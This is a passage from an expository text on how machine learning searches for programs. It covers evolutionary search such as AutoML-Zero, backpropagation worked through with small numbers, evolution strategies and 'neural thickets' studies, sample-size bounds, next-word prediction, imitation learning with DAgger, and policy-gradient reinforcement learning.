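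Friedberg and his colleagues did clearly succeed when they split a problem into parts and solved those in order, without any learning from rewards. Splitting a problem this way can greatly shorten the search. If each of two parts takes 100,000 random tries, finding both at once takes about 10 billion, while finding one and then the other takes about 200,000. But somebody has to know what the parts are and have a score for each.

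Six decades later, *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) got random changes to work in a much harder space. It searched for programs that were themselves learning algorithms, the kind of learner Turing had proposed. Each program had three parts. Setup filled a small memory with starting values, Predict computed an answer from an input, and Learn changed the memory after receiving the right answer. The programs were built from 65 operations at roughly high-school level, without derivatives or any concepts from machine learning. To score a program, the system trained it on several small tasks, tested it on further examples, and took the median result.

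The search began with a population of empty programs. In each cycle it picked a few programs at random (usually ten), copied the best of them, changed the copy, added it to the population and removed the oldest member. A change could insert or delete one instruction, rewrite a whole part of the program, or alter a detail such as where an instruction stores its result.

To find out how rare good programs were, the team also drew programs at random. They made good programs easier to find by fixing the number of instructions and allowing only the operations that a known solution uses. Even so, only one program in ten million learned a straight-line relationship as well as a standard method did. For slightly harder tasks of the same kind, good programs could be as rare as one in a trillion. Mutation and selection were five times as efficient as random drawing on the easiest task, and the gap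 grew quickly as the tasks got harder.

The search also had to be fast. Each processor core tested between 2,000 and 10,000 programs a second, and even at 10,000 a second, one core would need more than three years to draw 10^12 programs. Part of the speed came from skipping full tests of programs that seemed to compute the same function as an earlier one. The system ran each new program briefly on a fixed set of examples and recorded its predictions. If an earlier program had made the same predictions, the new one received the old score without a full test, which made the search four times faster.

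In one experiment, the right answers came from small neural networks with random weights. Random drawing no longer found any solution, but mutation and selection did. The solution depended on how many tasks were used to score each program. With a single task, the best program copied the network's formula and wrote its weights in as constants. With a hundred tasks, each with different weights, constants didn't work, and the search found a Learn part that adjusts the weights by gradient descent, using backpropagation to compute the slopes. The result is striking for a search that starts from random instructions, although the search could use only the operations that a two-layer network needs.

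A later experiment removed most of those restrictions and searched for algorithms that could learn to tell two kinds of object apart in small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection. The search used 10,000 processes for five days, which at the stated speeds comes to between 9 and 43 trillion candidates. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting algorithm did better than a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of objects not used in the search. After the researchers tuned its constants, the best algorithm reached 84.1% accuracy on full-size images, against 82.2% for the hand-designed network and 77.7% for a linear method. It was far less accurate than the best image recognisers, which rely on operations that the space didn't contain.

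The team also started the search from a working two-layer network and gave the network little training time. In all 30 repeats, the search evolved a step size that shrinks during training, a technique human designers often use. With ten times as many passes through the data, it did so in only 3 of 30 repeats.

Real and colleagues attribute the success to useful intermediate programs. One run started with an empty program, reached a linear predictor that corrects its own errors, and later arrived at a more elaborate one, with each program scoring better than the last. Friedberg's machine had no such intermediate programs, because its program either computed "and" or didn't.

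In a few small spaces, researchers can list every program and check whether such paths exist. Ma and Hermundstad (2024), in *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions*, did this for a foraging task in which an animal has to decide where to look for food as conditions change. Their space contains a quarter of a million programs, each with up to five internal states and a rule for selecting actions based on its past observations. Nearly all the good programs were connected by single mutations, so a search could move between them without passing through a bad one.

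Some spaces are harder to search. *How Santa Fe Ants Evolve* (2013) examined a standard test problem in which an artificial ant collects food along a trail. Some of the best programs can be turned into others by adding or removing one "move" instruction, but every other route between the best programs needs at least two changes. A search that changes one instruction at a time and never accepts a worse program can't take those routes.

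Ordinary code is often hard to search by making small edits, because replacing "<" with ">" can reverse what a program does, and most random edits stop it from running. One remedy is to choose the edits less randomly, for instance by having a language model propose them. Another is to search a different space, where small changes to a program usually have small effects.

### Following the slope

In a neural network, a slightly different weight usually gives a slightly different output. Calculus can then show how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, before anyone tries the change. A network with two weights, u and v, is enough to see how. It takes a number x and computes

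h = max(0, u × x)

output = v × h

Suppose the right answer for x = 2 is 5, and the weights start at u = 1 and v = 3. Then h is 2 and the output is 6. The loss is the squared difference between 6 and 5, which is 1.

We can now work backwards from the loss. If the output rises by a tiny amount, the loss rises by 2 × (6 − 5) = 2 times that amount. The output changes by h = 2 for each unit of v, so the slope of the loss with respect to v is 2 × 2 = 4. The output changes by v = 3 for each unit of h, so the slope with respect to h is 2 × 3 = 6. Finally, h changes by x = 2 for each unit of u, so the slope with respect to u is 6 × 2 = 12.

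Gradient descent multiplies each weight's slope by a small step size and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.01, v falls from 3 to 2.96 and u from 1 to 0.88. The new output is about 5.21, and the loss falls from 1 to about 0.044.

The step size matters because a slope describes the loss only near the current point. With a step size of 0.1, u would fall to −0.2, h and the output would both be 0, and the loss would be 25. Both slopes would also be 0, so gradient descent could never move again on this example. Much larger networks can also get stuck on flat stretches.

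This way of working backwards is called backpropagation. It saves work by reusing each result. In a longer network, the slope with respect to h would be used for every weight that comes before h, so it would only have to be computed once. When a network computes its output, each weight takes part in one multiplication per example. On the way back, each weight takes part in about two, one to find its own slope and one to pass a slope on to earlier layers. Computing all the slopes therefore takes about twice as much work as computing the output, or about three times as much with the output included, however many weights there are.

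An alternative to backpropagation is to test the weights one at a time. Raising u from 1 to 1.001 raises the loss from 1 to about 1.012, which gives a slope of about 12, as before. This needs no calculus, but it takes one extra evaluation for every weight. For a network with a billion weights, at a hundredth of a second per evaluation, testing every weight takes about 116 days, while backpropagation takes about three hundredths of a second. Training may need the full set of slopes hundreds of thousands of times.

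The computer has to keep the intermediate values from the forward calculation, such as h, in memory until the backward calculation uses them. For large networks, this takes a lot of memory.

Backpropagation also gets more information out of each evaluation. Friedberg's learner received a single success or failure for all 64 instructions, and a mutated program in AutoML-Zero received a single score. Gradient descent receives a separate number for every weight, which solves much of the credit problem that Minsky described. However, these numbers are accurate only for small changes to the current weights, and only for the examples used to compute the loss.

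In return, the developer has to restrict the space to programs whose weights vary continuously, and the score to a loss with a usable slope almost everywhere. A count of errors can't serve as the loss, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. The max in the small network has a corner at zero, but a single point does no harm, and software picks a slope there.

Many ordinary parts of a program don't fit either. An "if" statement takes one branch or the other, with no slope between them. A developer can make it smooth by running both branches and blending the results, with a weight that sets the proportions, but then the computer has to do the work of both branches every time. The blend may not make sense either, since there may be nothing relevant halfway between two memory addresses. The same difficulty arises when a program decides how many times to repeat a loop.

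Depth also makes a network harder to train. The slope for an early weight is a product with a factor for each later layer. If a network has 100 layers and each factor is 0.5, the product is about 10^(−30), and the early weights hardly move. If each factor is 1.5, the product is about 4 × 10^17, and one step moves them much too far. A common remedy is to have each layer add a correction to its input instead of replacing it, which makes each factor 1 plus something small. A somewhat larger ordinary network could compute the same things. Developers use this design because gradient descent works poorly without it, so they are choosing the space of programs to suit the search method.

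### Random changes to billions of weights

One family of methods works on the weights of a network without using slopes. It goes by the name of evolution strategies. The computer makes n copies of the network, adds a different random change to the weights of each copy, and scores them all. It then moves the original weights by

α × the average, over all copies i, of (scoreᵢ − mean score) × εᵢ

where εᵢ is the random change to copy i and α sets the size of the step. The weights therefore move towards the changes that did better than average and away from those that did worse.

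Suppose the "exclusive or" network has one adjustable weight w, we round its output to the nearest whole number, and the score is the number of right answers out of four. All four are right when w lies between −2.5 and −1.5. At w = −1.4 the slope is zero, so gradient descent can't move w. But if an evolution strategy makes random changes with a typical size (a standard deviation) of 0.2, about 31% of the copies land below −1.5 and get a perfect score, which moves w in the right direction. From w = −0.5, only about one copy in 3.5 million would land there, so an evolution strategy with a reasonable number of copies would be stuck too.

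For a long time few people expected this to work on large networks. In a space with N dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, the direction in which the score improves fastest. A small step in a random direction typically changes the score by only about 1/√N as much as the same step along the gradient. With a billion weights, that is about one part in 30,000. Averaging over many copies helps, but recovering the gradient with any accuracy takes about as many copies as there are weights, which is no better than testing the weights one at a time.

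*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless used an evolution strategy to fine-tune language models, adjusting all of their billions of weights. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for particular tasks. The paper reports that, compared with established versions of reinforcement learning, the method coped better with rewards that arrive late, trained more stably, worked across a wider range of starting models, and was less prone to reward hacking.

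These comparisons are the team's own, and they are with reinforcement learning, which uses backpropagation but can't differentiate the reward itself. If a test suite accepts or rejects a finished program, the result has no gradient with respect to the words the model chose. Reinforcement learning has to estimate from many attempts which choices deserve credit, and its estimates are noisy too. Gradients therefore give much less of an advantage in reinforcement learning than in training on examples with known answers.

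That doesn't explain how a search could make progress among billions of weights with a practical number of copies. The 1/√N calculation assumes that only one direction affects the score. In a model that has already learned a great deal from text, a fair number of random changes may improve performance on a given task. The search then needs to find only a useful direction, not the best one.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found, however, that pretraining, the first and largest stage, needs large populations. It judged methods that compare only two evaluations per update to be unsuitable for pretraining. Earlier researchers had used such methods to fine-tune language models with less memory, because without a backward pass the computer doesn't have to store the intermediate values. They reported results comparable to ordinary fine-tuning when training on examples with known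 answers.

A freer choice of score is perhaps the better reason to give up gradients. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy to make a model's answer to a question agree with its separate answer about whether it knows, so the score depends on both answers together. Developers do use gradients to train networks on losses that compare the outputs for two separate inputs. The paper therefore goes too far in claiming that standard backpropagation can't compute a gradient across the two answers because the model processes them as independent inputs. The greater obstacle is that the answers consist of words, and standard backpropagation can't pass a gradient through the all-or-nothing choice of a word. An evolution strategy needs only the final score, however many answers went into it and however the evaluator compared them.

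## Guiding the search with static data

Static data are examples that somebody collected before the search began. Mitchell's four days are static data, and so is the text that developers use to pretrain a language model. The candidate programs can't change the examples, so developers can score any number of programs on the same ones. But the search gets no guidance about situations that nobody recorded.

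### Training in batches

To take one exact step of gradient descent, a computer would have to run the network on every example in the collection. With billions of examples, that is a lot of work for one small change to the weights. Training instead repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of examples at random.
2. Run the network on each example and average the losses.
3. Use backpropagation to find the slope of that average for every weight.
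4. Use those slopes to take one step of gradient descent.

A batch of one example would need the least computation per update, but Wollowski (2024) points out in the course slides *Large Language Models* that the weights may then fluctuate. Suppose a network has a single weight w and outputs it, and that two people measured the same quantity and wrote down 2 and 4. The average squared loss is lowest at w = 3, where the first example has a slope of 2 and the second a slope of −2. With a step size of 0.1, training on the first example alone moves w to 2.8, and training on the second then moves it to 3.04, so w never settles. If each update uses both examples, the average slope at w = 3 is 0 and w stays there.

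The slope computed from a batch is still slightly wrong, even when the batch comes from a large collection. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a batch 100 times as large takes 100 times as much work but makes the slope only 10 times as accurate. For the same amount of work, many steps using small batches therefore usually make more progress than a few steps using large ones.

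### Predicting the next word

In pretraining, each example is some text, and the right answer is the word that comes next. (Real models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. The network gives each word a score. To turn the scores into probabilities, the computer raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results.

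The next word in the text is "all", and the network gave it a probability of 0.443. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that number, or about 0.81. If the next word had been "that", the loss would have been about 2.5. The slope of the loss for each wrong word's score is that word's probability, and the slope for the right word's score is that word's probability minus 1. The last column shows the result of subtracting each slope from its score once, with a step size of 1.

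| Word | Score | Probability | Slope | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.443 | −0.557 | 0.638 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.195 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.105 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.062 |

A real network computes the scores from its weights, so training can't change the scores directly. Backpropagation uses the four slopes to calculate a slope for every weight that helped produce the scores.

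Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer to each prediction is the next word. The six words "So long and thanks for all" give five predictions to correct, starting with "long" after "So". At each position the network receives the true preceding words, even if it would have predicted others. The Waterloo NLP course slides explain that this lets the computer train on all the positions at the same time. When a model writes its own text, it continues from its own predictions, so its errors can build up.

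Turing's point about rewards and punishments shows why text provides so much guidance. A teacher who answers yes or no supplies at most one bit per answer. If the model gave a word probability p, that word supplies log₂(1/p) bits. This is 1.2 bits for "all", and it would have been 3.6 if the word had been "that". A program that gets one reward for writing a whole page therefore gets far less guidance from the page than one that has to predict every word of it. Some of those bits are of little use, though, because they reflect the writer's chance choices.

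The logarithm also affects which models the search favors. Suppose "all" follows the phrase 70% of the time and "the" follows it 30% of the time. A model that gives "all" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is high whenever "the" comes up. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

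### How many examples are enough

Six rules still fitted all four of Mitchell's days, so four examples were too few to single out one rule. If the space of programs is finite and contains a perfect one, there is a simple bound on how many examples are enough.

Let |H| be the number of programs in the space, and m the number of examples, drawn independently at random. Let e be the highest error rate the developer will accept (a number such as 0.05, not the mathematical constant), and call a program bad if it is wrong more often than that. A bad program gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − e, so it gets all m right with probability less than

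(1 − e)^m ≤ exp(−e × m)

There are at most |H| bad programs. The chance that at least one of them fits every example is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is less than

|H| × exp(−e × m)

If the developer accepts a chance d of being misled, it is enough to make this no larger than d. Taking logarithms gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e

With that many examples, the developer can be confident that every program that fits them all is good, so it doesn't matter which program the search returns or how the search finds it.

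The example is again the yes-or-no functions of 20 bits, with e = 0.05 and d = 0.01. About 2.5 × 10^30 programs have at most 100 bits, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 70. Adding ln(100), which is 4.6, and dividing by 0.05 gives about 1,500 examples. For the space of all functions of 20 bits, |H| is 2^1,048,576 and the bound gives about 14.5 million examples, although only 1,048,576 different inputs exist. The bound is loose here, since about 3.1 million random draws would cover 95% of the inputs if all were equally likely. Even so, a learner searching a space that contains every function can do well only by seeing nearly all the inputs.

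Each extra bit of program length adds about 14 examples to the bound but doubles the time needed to try every program. A developer could collect 1,500 examples in an afternoon, but couldn't try every program of up to 100 bits in any realistic time. There can therefore be enough data to determine a short program, up to a few errors, long before anyone can find it.

With well-chosen questions, 101 answers would be enough, as calculated earlier. Random examples are less efficient because a program that is wrong on 5% of strings fails only about one example in 20.

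The figure of 1,500 examples depends on the assumption that a perfect program exists. Without that assumption, the developer has to estimate every program's error rate from the examples and pick the program with the lowest estimate. The standard bound then requires about 15,000 examples to get all the estimates within 0.05 of the truth with the same confidence. The examples must also come from the same source as the inputs the program receives later.

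For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the original formula gives about 220 billion examples, though networks often generalize from far fewer.

### What pretraining does for later search

Developers usually continue the search after pretraining because they want a model that solves problems or follows instructions. Simple arithmetic shows why they start from the pretrained weights instead of random ones.

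Suppose a checker can recognise a right answer, and the answer is 20 tokens long. A model that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 writes that answer with probability about 10^(−94). If pretraining raises the probability of each right token to 0.7, the whole answer comes up about once in 1,250 attempts, which is often enough for a search that samples answers and keeps the ones that pass the check.

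Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) made this idea precise in *The Coverage Principle* for a procedure that draws N answers from the model and keeps the best. They look at how often an answer from the training data is at least N times less likely under the model than in the data. The procedure can find such answers only by luck. They proved that it succeeds if these answers are rare enough and fails if they are common.

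Long answers seem to be a problem, because the model's excess loss (the part that a perfect predictor would avoid) adds up over the words. A guarantee based only on the loss requires about

N = exp(excess loss / accepted failure rate)

draws. With an excess loss of 2 over the whole answer and a failure rate of 10%, that is about 485 million. Chen and colleagues proved a better guarantee for the model that fits the data best, in which the length of the answer doesn't appear. In a small graph-reasoning task, the excess loss grew in proportion to the length while the share of poorly covered answers stayed about the same. Like the bound for finite spaces, their theory assumes that the space contains a perfect model, in this case one whose probabilities match the data exactly. It also helps only with tasks for which the data contain good answers reasonably often.

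Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, measured how far a later search has to move. They froze 18 pretrained models, most of which had also had further training, and let the search adjust only one list of numbers per layer, which the model adds to its intermediate values. Across 17 tasks, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%. A standard fine-tuning method reached 74.5%, but on one model it adjusted 9.2 million numbers, compared with about 40,000 in the lists. Because the lists are the same for every input, any difference between the answers to two questions still has to come from the frozen model.

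They also checked what the frozen models could already work out. The task was to map a list of made-up words to one of three answers by a hidden rule. When the rule depended on the first letter, a simple readout of the model's intermediate values recovered the answer before any further training, and the added lists learned the rule perfectly. Neither did much better than guessing, which is right one time in three, when the rule depended on the number of vowels. Across six rules and four models, the added lists never learned a rule that the readout couldn't recover.

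These abilities appear at different times. Gröger and colleagues tested saved copies of OLMo 2, an openly documented model with 7 billion weights, from different points in its pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, the added lists raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On science questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until it had been trained on 105 billion tokens. The first stage of pretraining used about 3.9 trillion tokens.

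### Random changes around a trained model

Evolution strategies may work on large trained models because many random changes to the weights improve them. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, already trained to follow instructions. They added a small random number to every weight, tested the changed model, and repeated this 500 times.

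On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, none of the changed versions of the smallest model did as well as the original. For the largest model, 64% of the changed versions matched or beat the original. On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

If random changes only shuffled which questions a model got right, about half of the changed models would match or beat the original, so a share a little above half is not very impressive. But the share of changes that gained at least five percentage points also rose with size, which shuffling alone wouldn't explain as easily. Changes that helped with one task also tended to hurt on others. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) reports the same kind of side effects and leaves open why trained models have such useful changes nearby.

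Gan and Isola turned the observation into a search method. They made 5,000 randomly changed copies of a pretrained model, scored each on 200 examples, kept the best 50, and combined their answers by vote. With the same amount of computing for training, the method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on models of up to 8 billion weights. Answering each question takes 50 times as much computing as with a single model. On networks without pretraining, the method scored close to zero at every size.

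A toy experiment suggests that variety in the training data matters. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves, then changed its weights at random. After training on waves, lines and several other shapes, the changed networks produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new test line well. After training on lines alone, the network already predicted the test line almost perfectly, and the changes produced little variety. Without training, small changes had almost no effect on the curve.

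It is less clear how common the improvements are in other models. Gröger and colleagues repeated the search on their 18 models with a stricter test. For each model, they made 300 random changes at each of several sizes, picked the 20 changed versions that scored best on 32 questions, and counted those that gained at least 10 percentage points on 64 new questions. On GSM8K, they found such improvements in 12 of the 18 models. But on average only 20% of the 20 finalists improved that much, and in 10 models the share was 3% or less.

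The share had no obvious relation to model size. It was 87% for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights and 12% for a Qwen3.6 model with 27 billion. These shares aren't comparable with Gan and Isola's, which count all the changes and include ties, and a strong model has less room to gain 10 points. Still, the smooth rise with size within one family may not hold for trained models in general. For nine other behaviours, such as answering in French or copying the input, the average share was 1.3%.

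The word "expert" also overstates some of the improvement. For one model with 3 billion weights, Gan and Isola found that 19.0 percentage points of the gain on GSM8K came from problems that the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then replaced the random weight changes with random numbers added to the score of each word in the model's vocabulary. Each list of numbers stayed the same at every step and for every question. They tried 1,000 lists, kept the best 50, and took a vote among the answers these produced. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%. The same number of random weight changes reached 74.7%, and a vote among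 50 ordinary random answers from the unchanged model, with no selection, reached 77.7%.

So the vote's success is poor evidence for hidden experts among the weights. It doesn't settle whether individual changed models improve, and Dufour and colleagues say useful programs may still lie nearby. They tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, while the highest shares in *Neural Thickets* came from the 32-billion-weight model.

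A search for one good model near the original can also pick a model that does better on the examples used for selection but worse on new problems. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) replaced blind guessing with a method that uses earlier scores to choose the next change. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, the score on the 200 selection examples rose from 37.0% to 44.6%, but accuracy on new problems fell from 30.7% to 28.6%.

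The finite-space bound describes this problem. If a program's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 200 random examples is typically off by about 3.5 percentage points. The best of 1,000 equally good programs would score about 11 points too high if their errors were independent. Slightly changed copies of one model make many of the same errors, so the effect on them is smaller. A more effective search makes the problem worse when there is no better program within its reach. Cendra and colleagues got better results on GSM8K when they used 1,000 examples for selection instead of 200.

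### The supply of text

More text would help with much of this, but the supply is limited. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power that developers use for pretraining quadruples each year. If both rates held for five years, developers would have 16% more text and about 1,000 times as much computing power. A common rule for using computing power efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens per weight, so larger models need more text.

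One response is to train on the same text several times. When Kim and colleagues did this with 200 million tokens and a model of 300 million weights, the loss on new text fell at first but rose again after too many repeats. Larger models didn't solve the problem, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

They got better results with stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if the examples keep pushing it away from zero. The largest models needed more than 30 times the usual amount of weight decay. With that change, the loss kept falling as the models grew, towards a predicted limit of 3.43. The team then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their outputs. Three models of 300 million weights each did better together than the predicted limit for a single model of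 any size.

The best combination, extrapolated to unlimited computing power, matched what the standard method would achieve with about five times as much text. The team's fitted curves suggest that this saving would persist with more data. But 200 million tokens is only about 1/20,000 of the text used in OLMo 2's first training stage, so the curves may not hold at that scale. In a test closer to normal practice, the team continued training an existing model on mathematical text and got better results from 4 billion tokens than the standard method got from 73 billion.

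These methods spend computing power to get more out of the same text. They can't supply facts or skills that the text doesn't contain.

### Errors and gaps in the examples

Even a few wrong examples undermine the bound of 1,500. If 1% of the answers are wrong, the chance that 1,500 examples are all right is about 3 in 10 million, so the perfect program will almost certainly disagree with some of them. A search that accepts only a perfect fit will then reject it, while a large enough space contains other programs that fit by reproducing the errors. The developer has to accept programs that miss some examples, so the larger bound of 15,000 applies again. If the errors follow a pattern, such as a common misconception, accepting misses and using more examples doesn't help either, because the program that repeats the misconception fits best.

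Gaps in the data cause trouble however many examples there are. Suppose all the examples of 20-bit parity begin with a 0. A program that computes parity fits them perfectly, but so does one that computes parity when the first bit is 0 and always answers yes when it is 1. Another million strings that begin with 0 won't distinguish the two programs.

Developers create some gaps when they clean the data. A later set of slides by Wollowski (2025), also titled *Large Language Models*, describes a collection of 156 billion tokens of English web text. Its makers removed duplicates, computer code, and sentences containing offensive words on a blocklist. A model trained only on this collection would see very little code. The blocklist may also remove news or medical writing that uses those words for good reasons.

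A sample can also miss rare cases by chance. If one answer in 10,000 is of a certain kind, a sample of 1,000 will contain none of that kind about 90% of the time. The model that best fits such a sample gives that kind of answer a probability of zero. Its expected loss is infinite, as Chen and colleagues note for a similar case, even though it is wrong only once in 10,000 times. This error is harmless for most uses, but not when the rare answer is the one that matters.

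### Predicting what people wrote

Even with unlimited text, all of it written by people, a perfect predictor would reproduce people's mistakes. If 30% of the people who answer a question get it wrong, the model with the lowest loss gives wrong answers a probability of 30%. Choosing the most likely answer would help in this case, but it would make things worse on questions that most people get wrong.

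The loss also weights every token equally, although some tokens usually matter more to the task than others. In a 200-token solution, for example, a single digit might decide whether the result is right. Further training might lower the loss by 0.02 on each of the other 199 tokens, because the model gets better at the style, while the probability of the right digit falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The loss would fall by about 4 on the style and rise by about 2.2 on the digit, so the total would improve even though the model now gets the result right one time in ten instead of nine.

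Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their graph-reasoning task. During training, the model's predictions kept getting closer to the data, but its coverage of the answers sometimes got worse. Choosing the saved copy with the best predictions worked less well than comparing the copies with each other for coverage. They also cite several studies in which better next-word prediction didn't lead to a better model after further training.

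Developers can narrow the gap with other static data. *Large Language Models* describes a second stage of training that uses the same loss as pretraining, but on instructions paired with good responses. The model then imitates people who were trying to do the task. Somebody still has to write or choose those responses, though, and the model is still scored on how well it matches them. Nobody had an example of AlphaEvolve's record arrangement of spheres before AlphaEvolve found it, so the search needed a way to score arrangements that weren't in any collection.

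## Guiding the search by acting in an environment

To make a program that steers a car, a developer can record an expert driver and train the program on the recordings just as on text, with each camera image as the input and the expert's steering as the right answer. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. The difficulty starts when the program drives, because its steering then affects what the camera shows next.

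### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a task has T steps, and in the situations the expert gets into, the program picks a different action from the expert with probability ε. If each mistake affected only its own step, the program would make T × ε mistakes on average. But the first mistake can lead to a situation that none of the recordings contain, and from there the program may go on making mistakes until the end. The first mistake comes at any given step with probability at most ε, and it can spoil at most T steps. Adding this up over all T steps gives a limit of

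T² × ε

mistakes. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell derived this bound, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some tasks really do show this growth. For example, let ε be 0.1%, and suppose the program never recovers from its first mistake. Over 100 steps it makes 4.9 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no consequences. Over 200 steps it makes 18.8, almost four times as many for a task twice as long.

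The team saw the problem in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A person drove, and a simple program learned to copy the steering from shrunken images of the game. Training on more of the person's laps didn't make the program fall off the track less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing situations:

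1. Train a program on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the program act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the collection, train on all of it, and return to step 2.

With one lap per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned program often got stuck right up against one. DAgger helped by adding those positions to the collection, with the right action for each.

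The team also trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, using the previous letter as a clue. Training with the true previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger, which trains with the program's own guesses of that letter, gave 85.5%. The gain is much smaller than in the games, presumably because a wrong letter affects only a small part of the next input.

DAgger's guarantee replaces T² × ε with roughly u × T × ε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately. u is small when the expert can recover within a few steps, but if one mistake can ruin the whole task, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than T² × ε.

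Later work narrows the claim about cloning. The older analysis counts wrong actions step by step. With n recordings and a space of |H| programs, it limits the error rate per step to about ln|H|/n. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead analyses the logarithmic loss, which language models use, over each whole recording. It shows that, up to a constant factor, ln|H|/n then limits the chance that the program departs from the expert anywhere in the task, however long the task is. If ln|H| is 70 and there are 7,000 recordings, that limit is about 1%. In a 100-step task worth one point per step, the program then loses about one point on average. The older bound allows a loss of 100 × 100 × 1% = 100 points, which is the whole score.

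This result requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, one program for all the steps, and a search space that contains the expert's own program. If the expert's choices are partly random, the quadratic growth can remain. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and longer tasks didn't widen the gap between the clone and the expert. The kart results are consistent with this, because the steering program was a linear function of an image 25 pixels wide, and no program of that kind is likely to match a human driver exactly.

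### One step of reinforcement learning

DAgger needs an expert to be available during training, and copying an expert doesn't guide a program towards doing better than the expert. Reinforcement learning also lets the program act and face the situations that result, but it guides the program with a reward instead of the expert's answers.

Suppose a program chooses among four actions and gives each a score of 0. As in next-word prediction, the computer turns the scores into probabilities, here 0.25 each. The program draws the second action and receives a reward of 1. The simplest method, called policy gradient, changes the scores as if the second action had been the correct next word in a text, and multiplies the change by the reward. With a step size of 1, the score of the second action rises by 0.75 and the other three each fall by 0.25. The second action's probability rises from 0.25 to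 about 0.475, and each of the others drops to about 0.175. If the reward had been 0, the scores would not have changed.

This works because of a short piece of algebra. The expected reward is the sum of p(a) × r(a) over all actions a, where p(a) is the probability of an action and r(a) its reward. The slope of p(a) with respect to any weight equals p(a) times the slope of ln p(a). Therefore

slope of expected reward = the sum, over all actions a, of p(a) × r(a) × slope of ln p(a)

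The right-hand side is an average over actions the program draws, so the computer can estimate it by letting the program act. The reward enters only as a number, so a game or a test suite can supply it even if nobody knows how the reward depends on the action.

If every reward is positive, the method makes whatever the program happened to do more likely. Developers therefore subtract an average reward, which leaves the slope correct on average and makes the estimate less noisy. For language models, a popular method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) gets this average from a group of attempts at the same problem. The multiplier for attempt i is

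Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 8 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets a multiplier of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is right, it gets about +3.9, and the other fifteen get about −0.26 each. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's multiplier.

Generating attempts is slow, so developers often take several steps on the same batch. By the second step, the attempts come from a slightly outdated model. A common safeguard, from a method called PPO, compares each token's new probability with the old one and stops rewarding changes beyond a set ratio. With a limit of 20%, a token that had a probability of 0.30 in a successful attempt gets no further push once it reaches 0.36.

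### Exploration

All of this works only if some attempts succeed. Suppose a task takes 10 choices among 4 actions, and only one sequence earns a reward. A program that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 4^10 = 1,048,576 attempts, which takes about 17 minutes at 1,000 attempts a second. With 20 choices, it takes about 35 years.

Until the first success, every reward is 0 and the program doesn't change, so its millionth attempt is no more likely to succeed than its first. Random choice is also the main way a language model explores. It draws each token from its probabilities, so it rarely tries approaches to which it assigns a low probability. Training can narrow the search further, because once one approach has earned rewards, the model uses it more and tries the alternatives less.

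### Credit assignment

After a success, the method has to divide one reward among many actions, the difficulty that held back Friedberg's learner with its 64 instructions. Suppose an attempt consists of 1,000 yes-or-no choices, all made at random, and only one of them affects the reward. The right choice brings an above-average reward, so the update makes it more likely, while the wrong choice becomes less likely. The update therefore always pushes that choice in the right direction, but it pushes each of the other 999 just as hard in a random direction.

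Averaging over n attempts divides each of these random pushes by about √n, but 999 of them together are about √999, or 32, times as large as one. The noise therefore shrinks to the size of the useful push after about 1,000 attempts. With 10,000 choices, this would take about 10,000 attempts.

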